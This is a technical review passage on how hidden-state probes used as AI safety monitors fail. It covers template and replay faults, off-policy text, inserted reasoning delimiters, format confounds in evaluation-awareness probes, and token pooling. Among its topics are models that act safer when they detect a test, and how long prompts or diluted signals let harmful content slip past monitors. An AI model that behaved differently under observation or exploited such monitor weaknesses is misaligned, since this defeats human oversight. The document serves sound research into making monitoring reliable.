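Researchers often save a model's text first and collect its hidden states later by running the text through the model again. If the weights haven't changed, the same tokens in the same positions give the same hidden states, apart from rounding errors. But software can alter the tokens before the second run, which can change the hidden states.

| Fault | What changes | How to detect it |
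|---|---|---|
| The template drops the reasoning from a stored reply | Hidden states in the answer no longer reflect the trace | Compare the number of tokens with the live run |
| The template inserts an empty thinking block | The closing delimiter follows no reasoning | Count the tokens between the delimiters |
| The template and the saved text both supply the opening delimiter | The trace begins with an extra tag | Look for two opening tags in a row |
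| The template and the tokenizer both supply the start token | Every later token moves by one place | Inspect the first two tokens |
| The tokenizer splits the saved text differently | Some tokens change, and saved positions no longer match | Compare the token numbers with the live run |

Dropping the reasoning causes the largest change. Suppose a 100-token prompt leads to a 2,000-token trace and then an answer. In the live run, the answer starts just after token 2,100. Replaying it through a template that removes the trace moves the start to about token 100. The answer's hidden states now reflect only the question and the answer so far. Hidden states also encode position, so the 2,000-token shift changes them too. A probe that worked on live answers could easily fail here, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the property isn't present in the answer.

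The shortened text, with earlier reasoning removed, is sometimes the right input. In the second turn of a real conversation, the template has already removed the first turn's reasoning, so the model processes its first answer without that reasoning. A researcher studying the second turn needs hidden states from the shortened text, while one studying how the model wrote the first answer needs the hidden states from when it was generated.

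The opening delimiter can also go missing. When the template supplies it, the model's output starts after it, so a researcher who saves only the output and later adds it to a prompt built without the tag gets a trace with no opening tag. Start tokens can be duplicated instead. According to Hugging Face's documentation, a chat template normally contains all the special tokens a model needs, so a tokenizer that adds its own will duplicate some of them. If tokens shift by one place, a probe that reads a fixed index will read the neighbouring token, which may be the word "assistant" instead of a line break. Subhnil and colleagues had a larger error of this kind, with readings up to 512 tokens too early.

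A fault that affects every example equally will usually lower a probe's score, which gives the researcher a reason to investigate, but a fault that affects one class more than the other can raise it. For example, if the harmful examples come from stored conversations with the reasoning removed and the harmless ones come from live runs, the closing delimiter follows a long trace only in the harmless class, and almost any probe will separate the two. The safest method is to save the token IDs during generation and replay them directly, without applying the template again.

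### Text the model did not write

Even a perfect replay can mislead if the model being probed didn't write the text. Text is on-policy if that model generated it, and off-policy if it came from a person or another model. Off-policy examples are convenient because models seldom lie or produce harmful text on request, while a person can write as many examples as needed.

After a model reads a token, its later hidden states can reflect how well that token matched its prediction. Text the model didn't generate (off-policy text) usually contains more words to which it assigned low probability. If all the deceptive examples are off-policy and all the honest ones are on-policy, a probe can separate them by how surprising the text is. The role-play test by von Klinski and colleagues had a related problem.

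A surface baseline can check for this without any hidden states. For a text of n tokens, the average surprise is

S = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

If S alone separates the two classes nearly as well as the probe does, the probe may have learned nothing about deception. Having the same source write both classes is better still, though this doesn't make the text typical of the model. At least some test examples should be on-policy, because the deployed monitor will read text that the model wrote itself.

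Bulut replayed saved traces through a compressed model, which is a milder case because the traces came from the original model and are still approximately on-policy for the compressed one.

Off-policy text also changes what a label means. When a person writes a lie in the assistant's turn and the model only processes it, the label "deceptive" describes the text, not deception by the model. A probe trained on such examples might learn to recognize false statements, which is useful, but a test on off-policy text can't show that it will detect deception by the model itself.

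### Closing delimiters that software inserts

A closing delimiter can be off-policy even when the model wrote everything before it, for example when an operator inserts one to stop a trace early. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined what four reasoning models do after such an insertion, using four mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark.

The experiment used two methods to decide when to stop the reasoning. DEER prompts the model for a trial answer when it writes "Wait", and stops if the model's confidence in that answer is high. DynaSoR prompts for an answer at fixed intervals and stops once the answers agree. The table shows how often the model later wrote another closing delimiter itself, averaged over the five benchmarks.

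| Model | Reasoning skipped from the start | Stopped by DEER | Stopped by DynaSoR | Model ended its own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 1.3% | 2.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0% | 16.3% | 28.4% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 60.3% | 33.9% | 22.8% | 0% |

The text before the second delimiter looks like continued reasoning. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, it contains nearly all the uses of "Wait", and it tends to be longer when the early stop cut off more of the trace (a correlation of 0.67). Second delimiters were also more common after larger cuts. On MATH-500 with DEER, their rate rose from near zero when the stop removed less than a fifth of the trace to about 40% when the stop removed more than nine-tenths.

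A model may still be reasoning even if it doesn't write a second delimiter. When Koh and colleagues prevented R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from writing one, its average answer grew from 1,252 to 2,189 tokens and its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 69.4%. Qwen3-14B seldom wrote a second delimiter, but its answers averaged 1,786 tokens when DynaSoR stopped its reasoning, compared with 822 when it ended the reasoning itself. Some of the extra text may be reasoning with no delimiter to mark its end.

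Koh and colleagues suspected that later tokens attend too little to the inserted delimiter, so they increased that attention. In R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, this lowered the rate of second delimiters under DEER from 16.3% to 3.8%. Increasing attention to the opening delimiter, or to a token ten places before the inserted delimiter, gave no clear reduction. In QwQ-32B, the rate fell much less, from 33.9% to 28.0%. QwQ-32B also wrote a second delimiter in 60% of cases where it skipped reasoning from the start, so Koh and colleagues think the model learned this pattern in training. An empty thinking block is therefore poor evidence that QwQ-32B isn't reasoning.

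In the attention experiment, the edit applies only to tokens after the inserted delimiter, so the delimiter's own hidden state is identical with and without the edit. Yet the model often resumes its reasoning in one case and usually answers in the other. That hidden state might still help predict what the model will do under normal conditions, but it does not alone determine whether the reasoning is over.

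Koh and colleagues did not train any probes, so it is unknown how much accuracy a probe would lose at an inserted delimiter. There are good reasons to expect some loss. A model that ends its own reasoning has often just written its final answer in a box, and a probe trained at natural delimiters can learn to use such signs of a finished solution. Boxed answers are rare before inserted delimiters. Natural delimiters also occur only in traces that the model finished, while a token limit mostly cuts off long traces, which tend to come from harder problems.

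The probe also cannot read reasoning that comes after the delimiter. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B resumed its reasoning on 99 MATH-500 problems after DEER had stopped it, and answered 91.9% of them correctly. When extra attention to the delimiter suppressed most of the resumed reasoning, accuracy on the same problems was 79.8%. So for at least 12% of these problems, whether the answer was right depended on what the model wrote after the inserted delimiter, and a correctness probe at that delimiter would have to predict the result of reasoning the model had not yet done.

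When a system stops traces early, its monitor's training examples should therefore include delimiters inserted by the same method, and the researcher should report scores for inserted and natural delimiters separately. If the model writes a second delimiter, the monitor can take another reading there. Some fixes for early stopping also change the probe site. Inserting two closing delimiters in a row reduced the rate of further delimiters in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B from 16.3% to 4.4%, but the second of the pair follows another delimiter instead of the model's reasoning. A probe trained on single delimiters would therefore need a new test before use.

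## Prompt format and wording that stand in for the label

A chat template is the same for every example unless software alters it, but the text inside it varies. Researchers often take a dataset's two classes from different places, such as an exam and a chat log, and the classes then differ in layout, vocabulary and subject as well as in the property of interest. A few characters can reveal the label. A forum audit, *probing is not enough a validity audit for any probe*, describes a probe for monitoring awareness, a model's recognition that someone is watching it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor removed a single tag from the prompts. Removing a random stretch of text of the same length made almost no difference.

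Three studies from 2026 look at this problem in detail. They all read hidden states from the prompt rather than from a reasoning trace, so their results apply most directly to monitors that judge a request before the model starts to reason.

### Three benchmarks for three kinds of reasoning

Sahoo and colleagues labelled 750 problems deductive, inductive or abductive, with each type taken from a different benchmark. The deductive problems came from LogiQA 2.0 (logic questions about a passage), the inductive ones from ARC-Challenge (science questions) and the abductive ones from αNLI (choosing the better explanation of two observations). Their probe could therefore have reached perfect accuracy just by identifying the benchmark.

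A regression that removed the effects of the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length brought probe accuracy down to chance. This would have happened even if the model did represent kinds of reasoning.

Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 during deduction and 0 otherwise. Every deductive problem comes from LogiQA, so the regression predicts roughly 1 for LogiQA and 0 for the other benchmarks, and subtracting that prediction leaves roughly 0 for every problem. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the regression may remove genuine signal, and they leave a version without the benchmark variable to future work.

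That version would probably leave accuracy high. With only LogiQA and ARC, which both have four answer options, the probe still separated the two almost perfectly, so it doesn't need a difference in the number of options. But it might still be detecting only which benchmark a question comes from.

The reported accuracy of 33.3% for a classifier that used only the number of options looks wrong. αNLI problems have two options and all the others have four, so a two-option problem is always abductive, and a fixed guess for the four-option problems is right half the time. That gives (250 + 250)/750 = 67%. Perhaps the option count never varied in the data the classifier received. The mistake doesn't change the regression result, because the benchmark already determines the number of options.

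Two further experiments provide weaker evidence than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. In the first, they compared each written solution with short descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning, and the closest description matched the label 42.5% of the time. They conclude that the model reasons in much the same way on all three benchmarks. But chance is 33.3%, and with 750 solutions the standard error is only about 1.7 percentage points, so the agreement is well above chance. Shared vocabulary might explain the excess, but the result doesn't show that the reasoning is uniform.

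In the second experiment, they pushed hidden states from one benchmark's average towards another's and counted how many wrong answers became right. Pushing in that direction corrected 40.0% of the wrong answers, while random directions corrected 31.7% on average. They used at most 15 problems, so the difference is about one problem, and the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

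The study shows that, for any model, perfect probe accuracy is no evidence of separate representations for kinds of reasoning when each kind comes from its own benchmark, but it doesn't show that Qwen3-14B lacks them. Thinking mode was off, but turning it on would have changed only the template tokens at the end of the prompt, so it would hardly have affected a probe at the last input token. A better test would compare kinds of reasoning within one benchmark, which Sahoo and colleagues suggest doing with LogiQA.

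### Real requests in the format of a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use (deployment). If a model behaves better when it detects a test, safety tests will make it look safer than it is. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* reports that probes can separate tests from deployment in Llama-3.3-70B and generalise to real test and deployment prompts.

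Tests usually look different from real requests. Many benchmark items are questions with lettered options, a format few people use when writing to a chatbot. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's context from its format by collecting four sets of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, a chat model without a reasoning trace.

| | Evaluation | Deployment |
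|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT requests that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Free-form | First turns of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogue | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The standard probe was trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages. The median ShareGPT message was originally less than half as long as the median question, so Devbunova matched the two sets for length. The paired probe was trained on all four sets so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of each set that each probe classed as evaluation. The last column shows the shares for a perfect detector of benchmark format.

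| Prompts | Standard probe | Paired probe | Format alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% | 100% |
| MuTual dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT messages | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |
| ShareGPT rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% | 100% |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like a format detector. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages in an academic style without the benchmark structure, the probe flagged almost none of them, so it responds to layout rather than tone. Some of the benchmark-style rewrites originally contained filled-in answers, but these can't explain why the probe flagged the rewrites, because removing the answers raised the share flagged from 55–70% to about 94%.

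Whether the standard probe is wrong depends on what the label "evaluation" means. A real request rewritten as a four-option question looks like an exam question, so a model could reasonably take it for a test. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue, however, may contain no hint that it comes from a test. The probe is wrong about both sets if the label refers to where a prompt came from, but it could be right about both if the label refers to what the model takes the situation to be. Devbunova's labels record only the origin, so the results fit either reading. Devbunova claims only that the standard probe can't isolate evaluation awareness, not that models lack it.

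### Did the paired probe learn context?

Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the difference in context, but the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. Three of the four sets each come from a single source or rewriting process, and the fourth comes from three well-known benchmarks. The rewritten requests also keep the subject matter of ShareGPT, which may be enough for the probe to group them with the original messages.

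If each of the four sets of prompts forms a tight cluster, a linear probe can easily put any two clusters on one side, whether or not they have anything in common. In three or more dimensions, a flat boundary can divide four points into any two groups as long as the points don't all lie in one plane, and the hidden states here have thousands of dimensions. The held-out prompts came from the same four clusters, so a high score on them doesn't rule out that the probe grouped unrelated clusters.

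A researcher could check this with deliberately meaningless labels, putting the benchmark questions and ShareGPT messages in one class and the MuTual dialogues and rewritten requests in the other. If a probe separated these classes just as well, the paired probe's success would be weak evidence that it detects context.

Devbunova ran a more direct test on prompts from new sources, AdvBench and HarmBench, which are two collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Neither probe classed any of the prompts as evaluation. Perhaps nothing in these prompts distinguishes them from ordinary harmful requests, but the result still does not support the idea that the paired probe recognises evaluations in general.

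In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran the transfer in the other direction. They built probes for ten Gemma models from a separate set of contrasting prompts and tested them on Devbunova's data. The best layer's AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75 across models. The average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60, so choosing the best of 25 or more layers may account for much of the apparent success. They also asked models directly whether each prompt was an evaluation, and the best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622.

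### The same tasks with different wording

Researchers can avoid mixing sources by putting the same tasks in two prompt wrappers, one that announces a test and one that describes ordinary use. They then find a direction with the difference-of-means method and score the model by how well this direction separates other test prompts from real requests. Researchers have compared these scores across models to find out whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

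Published results conflict on how the score changes with model size. An earlier study of 15 models found a positive correlation of 0.60 between the two. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found that AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.660 and then 0.586 as Gemma 2 models grew from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and that it rose and fell irregularly in Qwen2.5.

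Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, investigated how much such results depend on the wrappers. Noël wrote six evaluation wrappers and six deployment wrappers, and put each of the 36 possible pairs around identical tasks. The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models and averaged hidden states over the prompt's tokens. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, where 0 means no separation and 0.5 means perfect separation.

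The table shows three of the pairs. These three differ only in their deployment wrappers and share an evaluation wrapper that tells the model that human supervisors are watching the session.

| Deployment wrapper | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
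| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Evaluation awareness appears to grow with size under the first wrapper and shrink under the third. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94.

Correlations based on four models can be misleading. In the last row, the three larger models score almost the same, so the strong negative correlation comes almost entirely from the smallest one. To check whether the slopes were noise in the 400 scoring prompts, Noël repeatedly split the prompts in half and calculated every slope on each half. The two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.78, which implies 0.87 for the full set. The slopes therefore depend on the wrappers, at least for these four models.

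Noël later repeated the experiment on two more families, and each again produced both signs.

| Family | Models | Range of correlations | Positive correlations | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3, thinking off | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3, thinking on | 6 | −0.654 to +0.977 | 67% | 2.3% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

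"Thinking on" here refers only to the template, because the probe still reads the prompt. In OLMo-2, five of six wrapper pairs give a positive correlation, so size may have some real effect there, but testing a single pair would still give the opposite result one time in six.

### How much the directions have in common

Noël also measured the cosine similarity between directions. It averaged 0.9995 for directions from the same wrapper pair but different halves of the tasks, and 0.37 (an angle of about 68°) for directions from different pairs.

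The first number is weaker evidence than it appears because the tasks are identical on both sides of each contrast, so their contribution largely cancels and leaves the effect of the wrappers. Even a single task gives nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.9925. A direction can therefore be almost perfectly stable across tasks without representing the concept the researcher intended.

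The second number is an average. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to something that all wrapper pairs share, 39.9% to the evaluation wrapper and 31.5% to the deployment wrapper. For directions of equal length, the expected cosine is the sum of the shares that two pairs have in common:

| What two pairs share | Number among the other 35 pairs | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
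| The evaluation wrapper | 5 | 0.273 + 0.399 = 0.672 |
| The deployment wrapper | 5 | 0.273 + 0.315 = 0.588 |
| Neither wrapper | 25 | 0.273 |

The average over the 35 pairs is 0.375, which matches the measured value. Two researchers who wrote their wrappers independently would get directions about 74° apart, as in the last row.

The same shares show how much a researcher gains by averaging directions. With six wrappers on each side, the parts specific to one wrapper shrink to a sixth, so the common part makes up

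0.273 / (0.273 + 0.399/6 + 0.315/6) ≈ 0.70

of the variance, up from 0.27 for a single pair. This is useful even for someone who only wants to monitor one model. But the common part isn't necessarily evaluation awareness. It also includes anything else that separates all six evaluation wrappers from all six deployment wrappers, such as a more formal tone.

### Variance components

Noël next measured how much of the variation in the scores comes from the models and how much from the wording. Suppose two models receive these scores with two wrapper pairs:

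| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Both models average 0.15, and so do both wrapper pairs, so all the variation comes from the interaction between model and pair. Which model scores higher depends on the wording. If pair 2 had lowered both models' scores by 0.10, the wording would have affected the scores but not the ranking. A variance component is the amount of variation due to one source, such as the model, the wrapper pair or their interaction.

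In the Qwen2.5 experiment, differences between the models account for only 0.8% of the variance. The interaction between model and wrapper pair is 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and scoring prompts, so adding scoring prompts barely helps. The model rankings also differ greatly from one wrapper pair to another. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, is only 0.066 across the 36 wrapper pairs.

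Choices that papers rarely report can matter even more. Noël wrote 12 versions of the method, all consistent with its published description. They differed in which layers they included, whether they dropped start and blank tokens, whether they shortened long prompts, and how the prompt file marked line breaks. In a separate analysis, the choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source. During the project, changing only the type of line break reversed the sign of one of Noël's main results.

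The 0.8% figure describes one score on four related models, and the score may be a poor measure. The figure therefore doesn't mean that models hardly differ in evaluation awareness. The share was higher in the other families, although still only 13.1% in OLMo-2.

### How many wrappers a comparison needs

Variance components also make it possible to calculate how many wrapper pairs a researcher needs. Let V stand for a variance component, k for the number of wrapper pairs and n for the number of blocks of scoring prompts. The reliability of a ranking of models is

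reliability = V(model) / [ V(model) + V(model × wrapper)/k + V(model × prompts)/n + V(rest)/(kn) ]

Reliability is close to 1 if new wrappers and prompts would produce much the same ranking, and close to 0 if the ranking is mostly an accident of the ones chosen. With one wrapper pair and one block of prompts, it is 0.018. The conventional target is 0.80, and the number of wrappers it takes depends on the assumptions:

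| Assumption | Needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
|---|---|
| Models differ as much as published scores suggest | About 9 wrapper pairs |
| Evaluation and deployment wrappers count as separate sources of variance | 56 evaluation wrappers |
| Models differ as much as Noël measured in OLMo-2 | 10 wrapper pairs |
| Models differ as little as Noël measured in Qwen2.5 | No number is enough |

In the last case, reliability levels off at 0.54 because the scoring prompts add error. A larger scoring set would raise this limit, but the researcher would still need many wrappers. With unlimited scoring prompts, one pair gives a reliability of only 0.021, which means V(model × wrapper) is about 47 times V(model). Reaching 0.80 requires V(model × wrapper)/k to be at most a quarter of V(model), so k would have to be about 190.

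Nine or ten pairs is therefore a reasonable minimum for models that differ clearly, and closely matched models may not be worth ranking. These numbers are rough because the main estimates come from only four models. Noël also recommends reporting the score for every wrapper pair, since an average hides how much the result depends on wording.

### A scoring set that word counts can separate

The 400 scoring prompts have the problem that Devbunova identified. The evaluation prompts are synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the deployment prompts are real requests. Noël trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" and "would" pointed to a test, while "write" and "message" pointed to a real request. The classifier learned from the scoring set's labels and the probe didn't, so this result doesn't show that word counts beat the probe. But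 any direction related to multiple-choice format will score well on these prompts.

Even a meaningless direction will score above zero, because the score comes from the best layer and ignores the sign. To measure how far above, Noël took the contrasting prompts Manek had released and randomly swapped the evaluation and deployment sides within each pair. The resulting directions carry no consistent information about evaluation, yet for four Qwen2.5 models they reached 70 to 116% of the published scores.

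For the smallest model, Manek's AUROC of 0.711 gives a score of 0.211. Manek's released code contains two prompt layouts, and there is no record of which one produced the published results. The meaningless directions average 0.148 with one layout and 0.206 with the other, so the published score is about two standard deviations above their average with the first layout but barely above it with the second.

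Manek also reported that the layer with the highest score moves from late to early as models grow. Noël found that this layer is hard to locate reliably, because resampling the prompts typically moved it across 26% of the model's layers, and across 83% in the worst case. The earlier correlation with size across 15 models held up better, falling only from +0.60 to +0.56 after Noël corrected for choosing the best layer. However, Noël could not run the stricter test with meaningless directions on those models.

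A scoring set like this can also make a probe look robust. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on prompts from the same dataset and then altered the held-out prompts. On the hardest version, Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy at recognising evaluations fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, while the probe's AUROC stayed above 0.98. They conclude that the alterations damage the model's answer but not its internal representation. However, the alterations only add text before or after each prompt. Multiple-choice questions keep their format, so a probe that relies on format would do just as well.

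Surface cues don't fully explain the accuracy of every probe. In *Structured but Silent*, probes that predicted which capabilities a request needs still beat text classifiers when the wording was deliberately misleading. Their lead over classifiers based on word counts ranged from about 12 percentage points, for predicting the source of the needed information, to 23 points, for predicting the type of transformation requested. Evaluation-awareness probes need a similar test with misleading surface cues.

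### Evidence that models do recognise tests

Some later work supports the view that models distinguish tests from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that describe the listener as either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it at the last prompt token on six models, most of them reasoning models. The direction separated prompts in the honesty benchmark MASK from real chats, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model.

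They argue that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because the 16 pairs match in style, length and topic. This matching guards against surface differences when building the direction, but they acknowledge that MASK and the real chats still differ in all three respects. They also report a control with random directions, which makes a general property of the hidden states a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a direction for something like formality. They used only one set of wrappers, so Noël's objection applies to any comparison between their models.

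Steering gives better evidence that the direction affects what models write. When Heidari and colleagues added the evaluation side of the direction to the hidden states, models mentioned being tested more often. A judge model rated each response from 0 (no awareness) to 3 (changing behaviour because of the test). The average rating rose by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B but only 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Since the training pairs contain words such as "evaluator", part of this effect could come from models simply writing more about evaluation.

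Without steering, the probe's score barely correlated with whether a model mentioned being tested (below 0.19 at every layer). But at least 93.9% of each model's responses were rated 0, so there was little variation for the probe to predict.

Models may also recognise tests partly by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. Format and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the stated reasons in models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% in models of around 12 billion. Most of the other reasons involved recognising a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

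A model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, but an intervention gave similar results. Rewriting the prompts to remove test-like features changed the answer from "evaluation" to "deployment" in 59.5% of cases for Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% for the larger Phi-3 Medium. Steering the hidden states changed it in 23.5% and 41.0% of cases, respectively. If small models do rely on format to recognise tests, removing every trace of format from a probe would also remove most of what the probe is meant to detect.

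### Measures that barely agree

Nayan and colleagues argue that evaluation awareness is several abilities rather than one. They collected six measures for up to 37 models, including how well a model classifies transcripts as tests, how well a probe does, and how much a model's safety changes with the framing of a request. Only one of the 15 correlations between these measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests changed their behaviour less when the framing changed (−0.79), even after adjustment for model size. The correlation between recognising tests and the probe's score was −0.11.

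The weak correlations may reflect poor measurement as well as separate abilities. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, the correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √(r₁r₂), even if they measure the same thing. Nayan and colleagues' probe uses much the same method and prompts as the one Noël studied. If it had Noël's single-wrapper reliability of 0.018, its correlation with a perfect measure of the same ability would be at most about 0.13. With the 0.26 that Noël found for OLMo-2, the limit would be about 0.51. Nayan and colleagues' models are more varied than Noël's, so the true limit may differ, but a correlation near zero isn't enough to show that the probe and the model's own answers reflect separate abilities.

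Labels based on the model's response, rather than on the origin of the prompt, would help settle this. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes a dataset in which test and deployment contexts differ only in writing style. The system prompt tells the model to add type hints (notes on what kind of data each variable holds) to its Python code if it suspects a test, so the code shows whether it suspected one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to write a neutral marker in its answer when it recognises a test, without saying so in words.

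*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses real tasks from records of the institute's staff working with Claude Code, a coding agent. Adding these tasks lets researchers tell whether a model recognises a test from the task it receives or from the simulated environment around it.

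## How averaging over tokens changes the result

Noël averaged hidden states over all the tokens of a prompt, while Heidari and colleagues used only the last token's. This choice can greatly change a probe's score, especially on reasoning traces, which range from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands. Some ways of combining tokens give long texts higher scores, and others make a short signal hard to detect in a long text.

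### Five pooling rules

Let s(t) = w·h(t) + b be a linear probe's score for token t in a text of n tokens. The last column of the table shows each rule's result for four tokens with scores of 0.2, 3.0, −0.4 and 0.

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s(n) | 0 |
| Mean | (1/n) Σ s(t) | 0.7 |
| Maximum | max over t of s(t) | 3.0 |
| Cumulative maximum | M(t) = max over i ≤ t of s(i) | 0.2, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
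| Attention | Σ a(t) s(t), with a(t) = exp(q·h(t)) / Σ exp(q·h(i)) | 2.6 |

In attention pooling, a learned vector q determines how much weight each token gets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training q together with the probe's other weights. The example assumes q·h(t) equals the token's score, so the second token gets most of the weight.

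With a linear probe, averaging the token scores gives the same result as scoring the average hidden state, but the maximum score can differ from the score of the entry-by-entry maximum. For example, suppose two tokens have hidden states (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the probe has w = (1, 1) and b = 0. Each token scores 3, so the maximum score is 3. The entry-by-entry maximum is (3, 3), which scores 6, although neither token has that hidden state. The running score of Chrabąszcz and colleagues uses the entry-by-entry maximum, and it can fall as the trace goes on because some of the final weights are negative.

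Although the last token can draw on everything before it, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that a single hidden state holds a compressed and filtered version of the earlier context, and that pooling over tokens can recover information that no single position retains.

The best pooling rule depends on the task. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), mean pooling of Qwen2.5-14B's hidden states was 85% accurate on a banking text-classification task, compared with 34% for last-token pooling. For predicting the next token, last-token pooling was more accurate, at 91% versus 54%. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), last-token pooling was best at detecting environmental content, while maximum pooling was best for social and governance content.

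### How length enters the score

Suppose a probe has learned nothing, and each token's score is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The highest of 100 scores is about 2.5 on average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. Maximum pooling therefore gives longer traces higher scores on average, just because they have more tokens.

Suppose an operator sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless 100-token texts raise a false alarm. A harmless 10,000-token text amounts to 100 such texts joined together, and it avoids an alarm only if all 100 parts do. The chance of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 99.4%.

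Maximum pooling can also raise AUROC when length goes with the label. If one trace has m tokens and another has n, the highest of all m + n scores is equally likely to fall on any token. The first trace therefore gets the higher maximum with probability

m / (m + n)

If wrong traces are twice as long as correct ones, this useless probe has an AUROC of 0.67 for detecting errors. The length ratios from *U-Space*, 1.33 to 4.79, would give AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.83 if every trace had the median length for its class.

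Real token scores are correlated, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If scores change only every 50 tokens, a trace of 10,000 tokens has about 200 independent scores, and the expected maximum is about 2.7 instead of 3.9. The ratio m/(m + n) stays the same, because the number of independent scores grows in proportion to length. But if something like the topic shifts all the scores in a trace by the same amount, length matters less and AUROC moves back towards 0.5.

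Mean pooling has the opposite problem. Suppose the model plans something harmful in a passage of 20 tokens, and each of those tokens scores 3 higher than it otherwise would. This raises the mean by 60/n, which is 0.3 in a text of 200 tokens and 0.012 in a text of 5,000. The noise in the mean shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n. The table compares harmful and harmless texts of equal length, again assuming independent token scores.

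| Length | Rise in the mean | Standard deviation of the mean | AUROC, mean pooling | AUROC, maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 0.3 | 0.071 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 5,000 tokens | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.73 | 0.98 |

Maximum pooling handles this case much better because the signal is short and strong. Mean pooling works better when a weak signal is spread over the whole text. If each of the 5,000 tokens scores 0.1 higher in one class, mean pooling separates the classes almost perfectly, while maximum pooling has an AUROC of only about 0.6.

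Attention pooling can also lose a short signal. If one token's q·h(t) is 5 higher than every other token's, its weight in a text of n tokens is e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 43% for 200 tokens but only 3% for 5,000. Training the probe on longer texts could correct this by increasing the gap.

The last-token formula doesn't include the trace length n, but length can still affect the probe through the hidden state, which encodes position. Length can also affect it through the token limit, because a finished trace ends with a closing delimiter, while one that hit the limit ends at an arbitrary word. A last-token probe can therefore easily detect which traces ran too long.

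### Production probes on very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) encountered both problems at Google DeepMind, as they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes are designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, without any reasoning trace. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and also used short prompts to set the alarm thresholds. They then tested the probes on prompts close to the model's limit of about a million tokens, which they made by placing short requests before, after or between code repositories.

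| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of linear scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 10 maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
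| Maximum over 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

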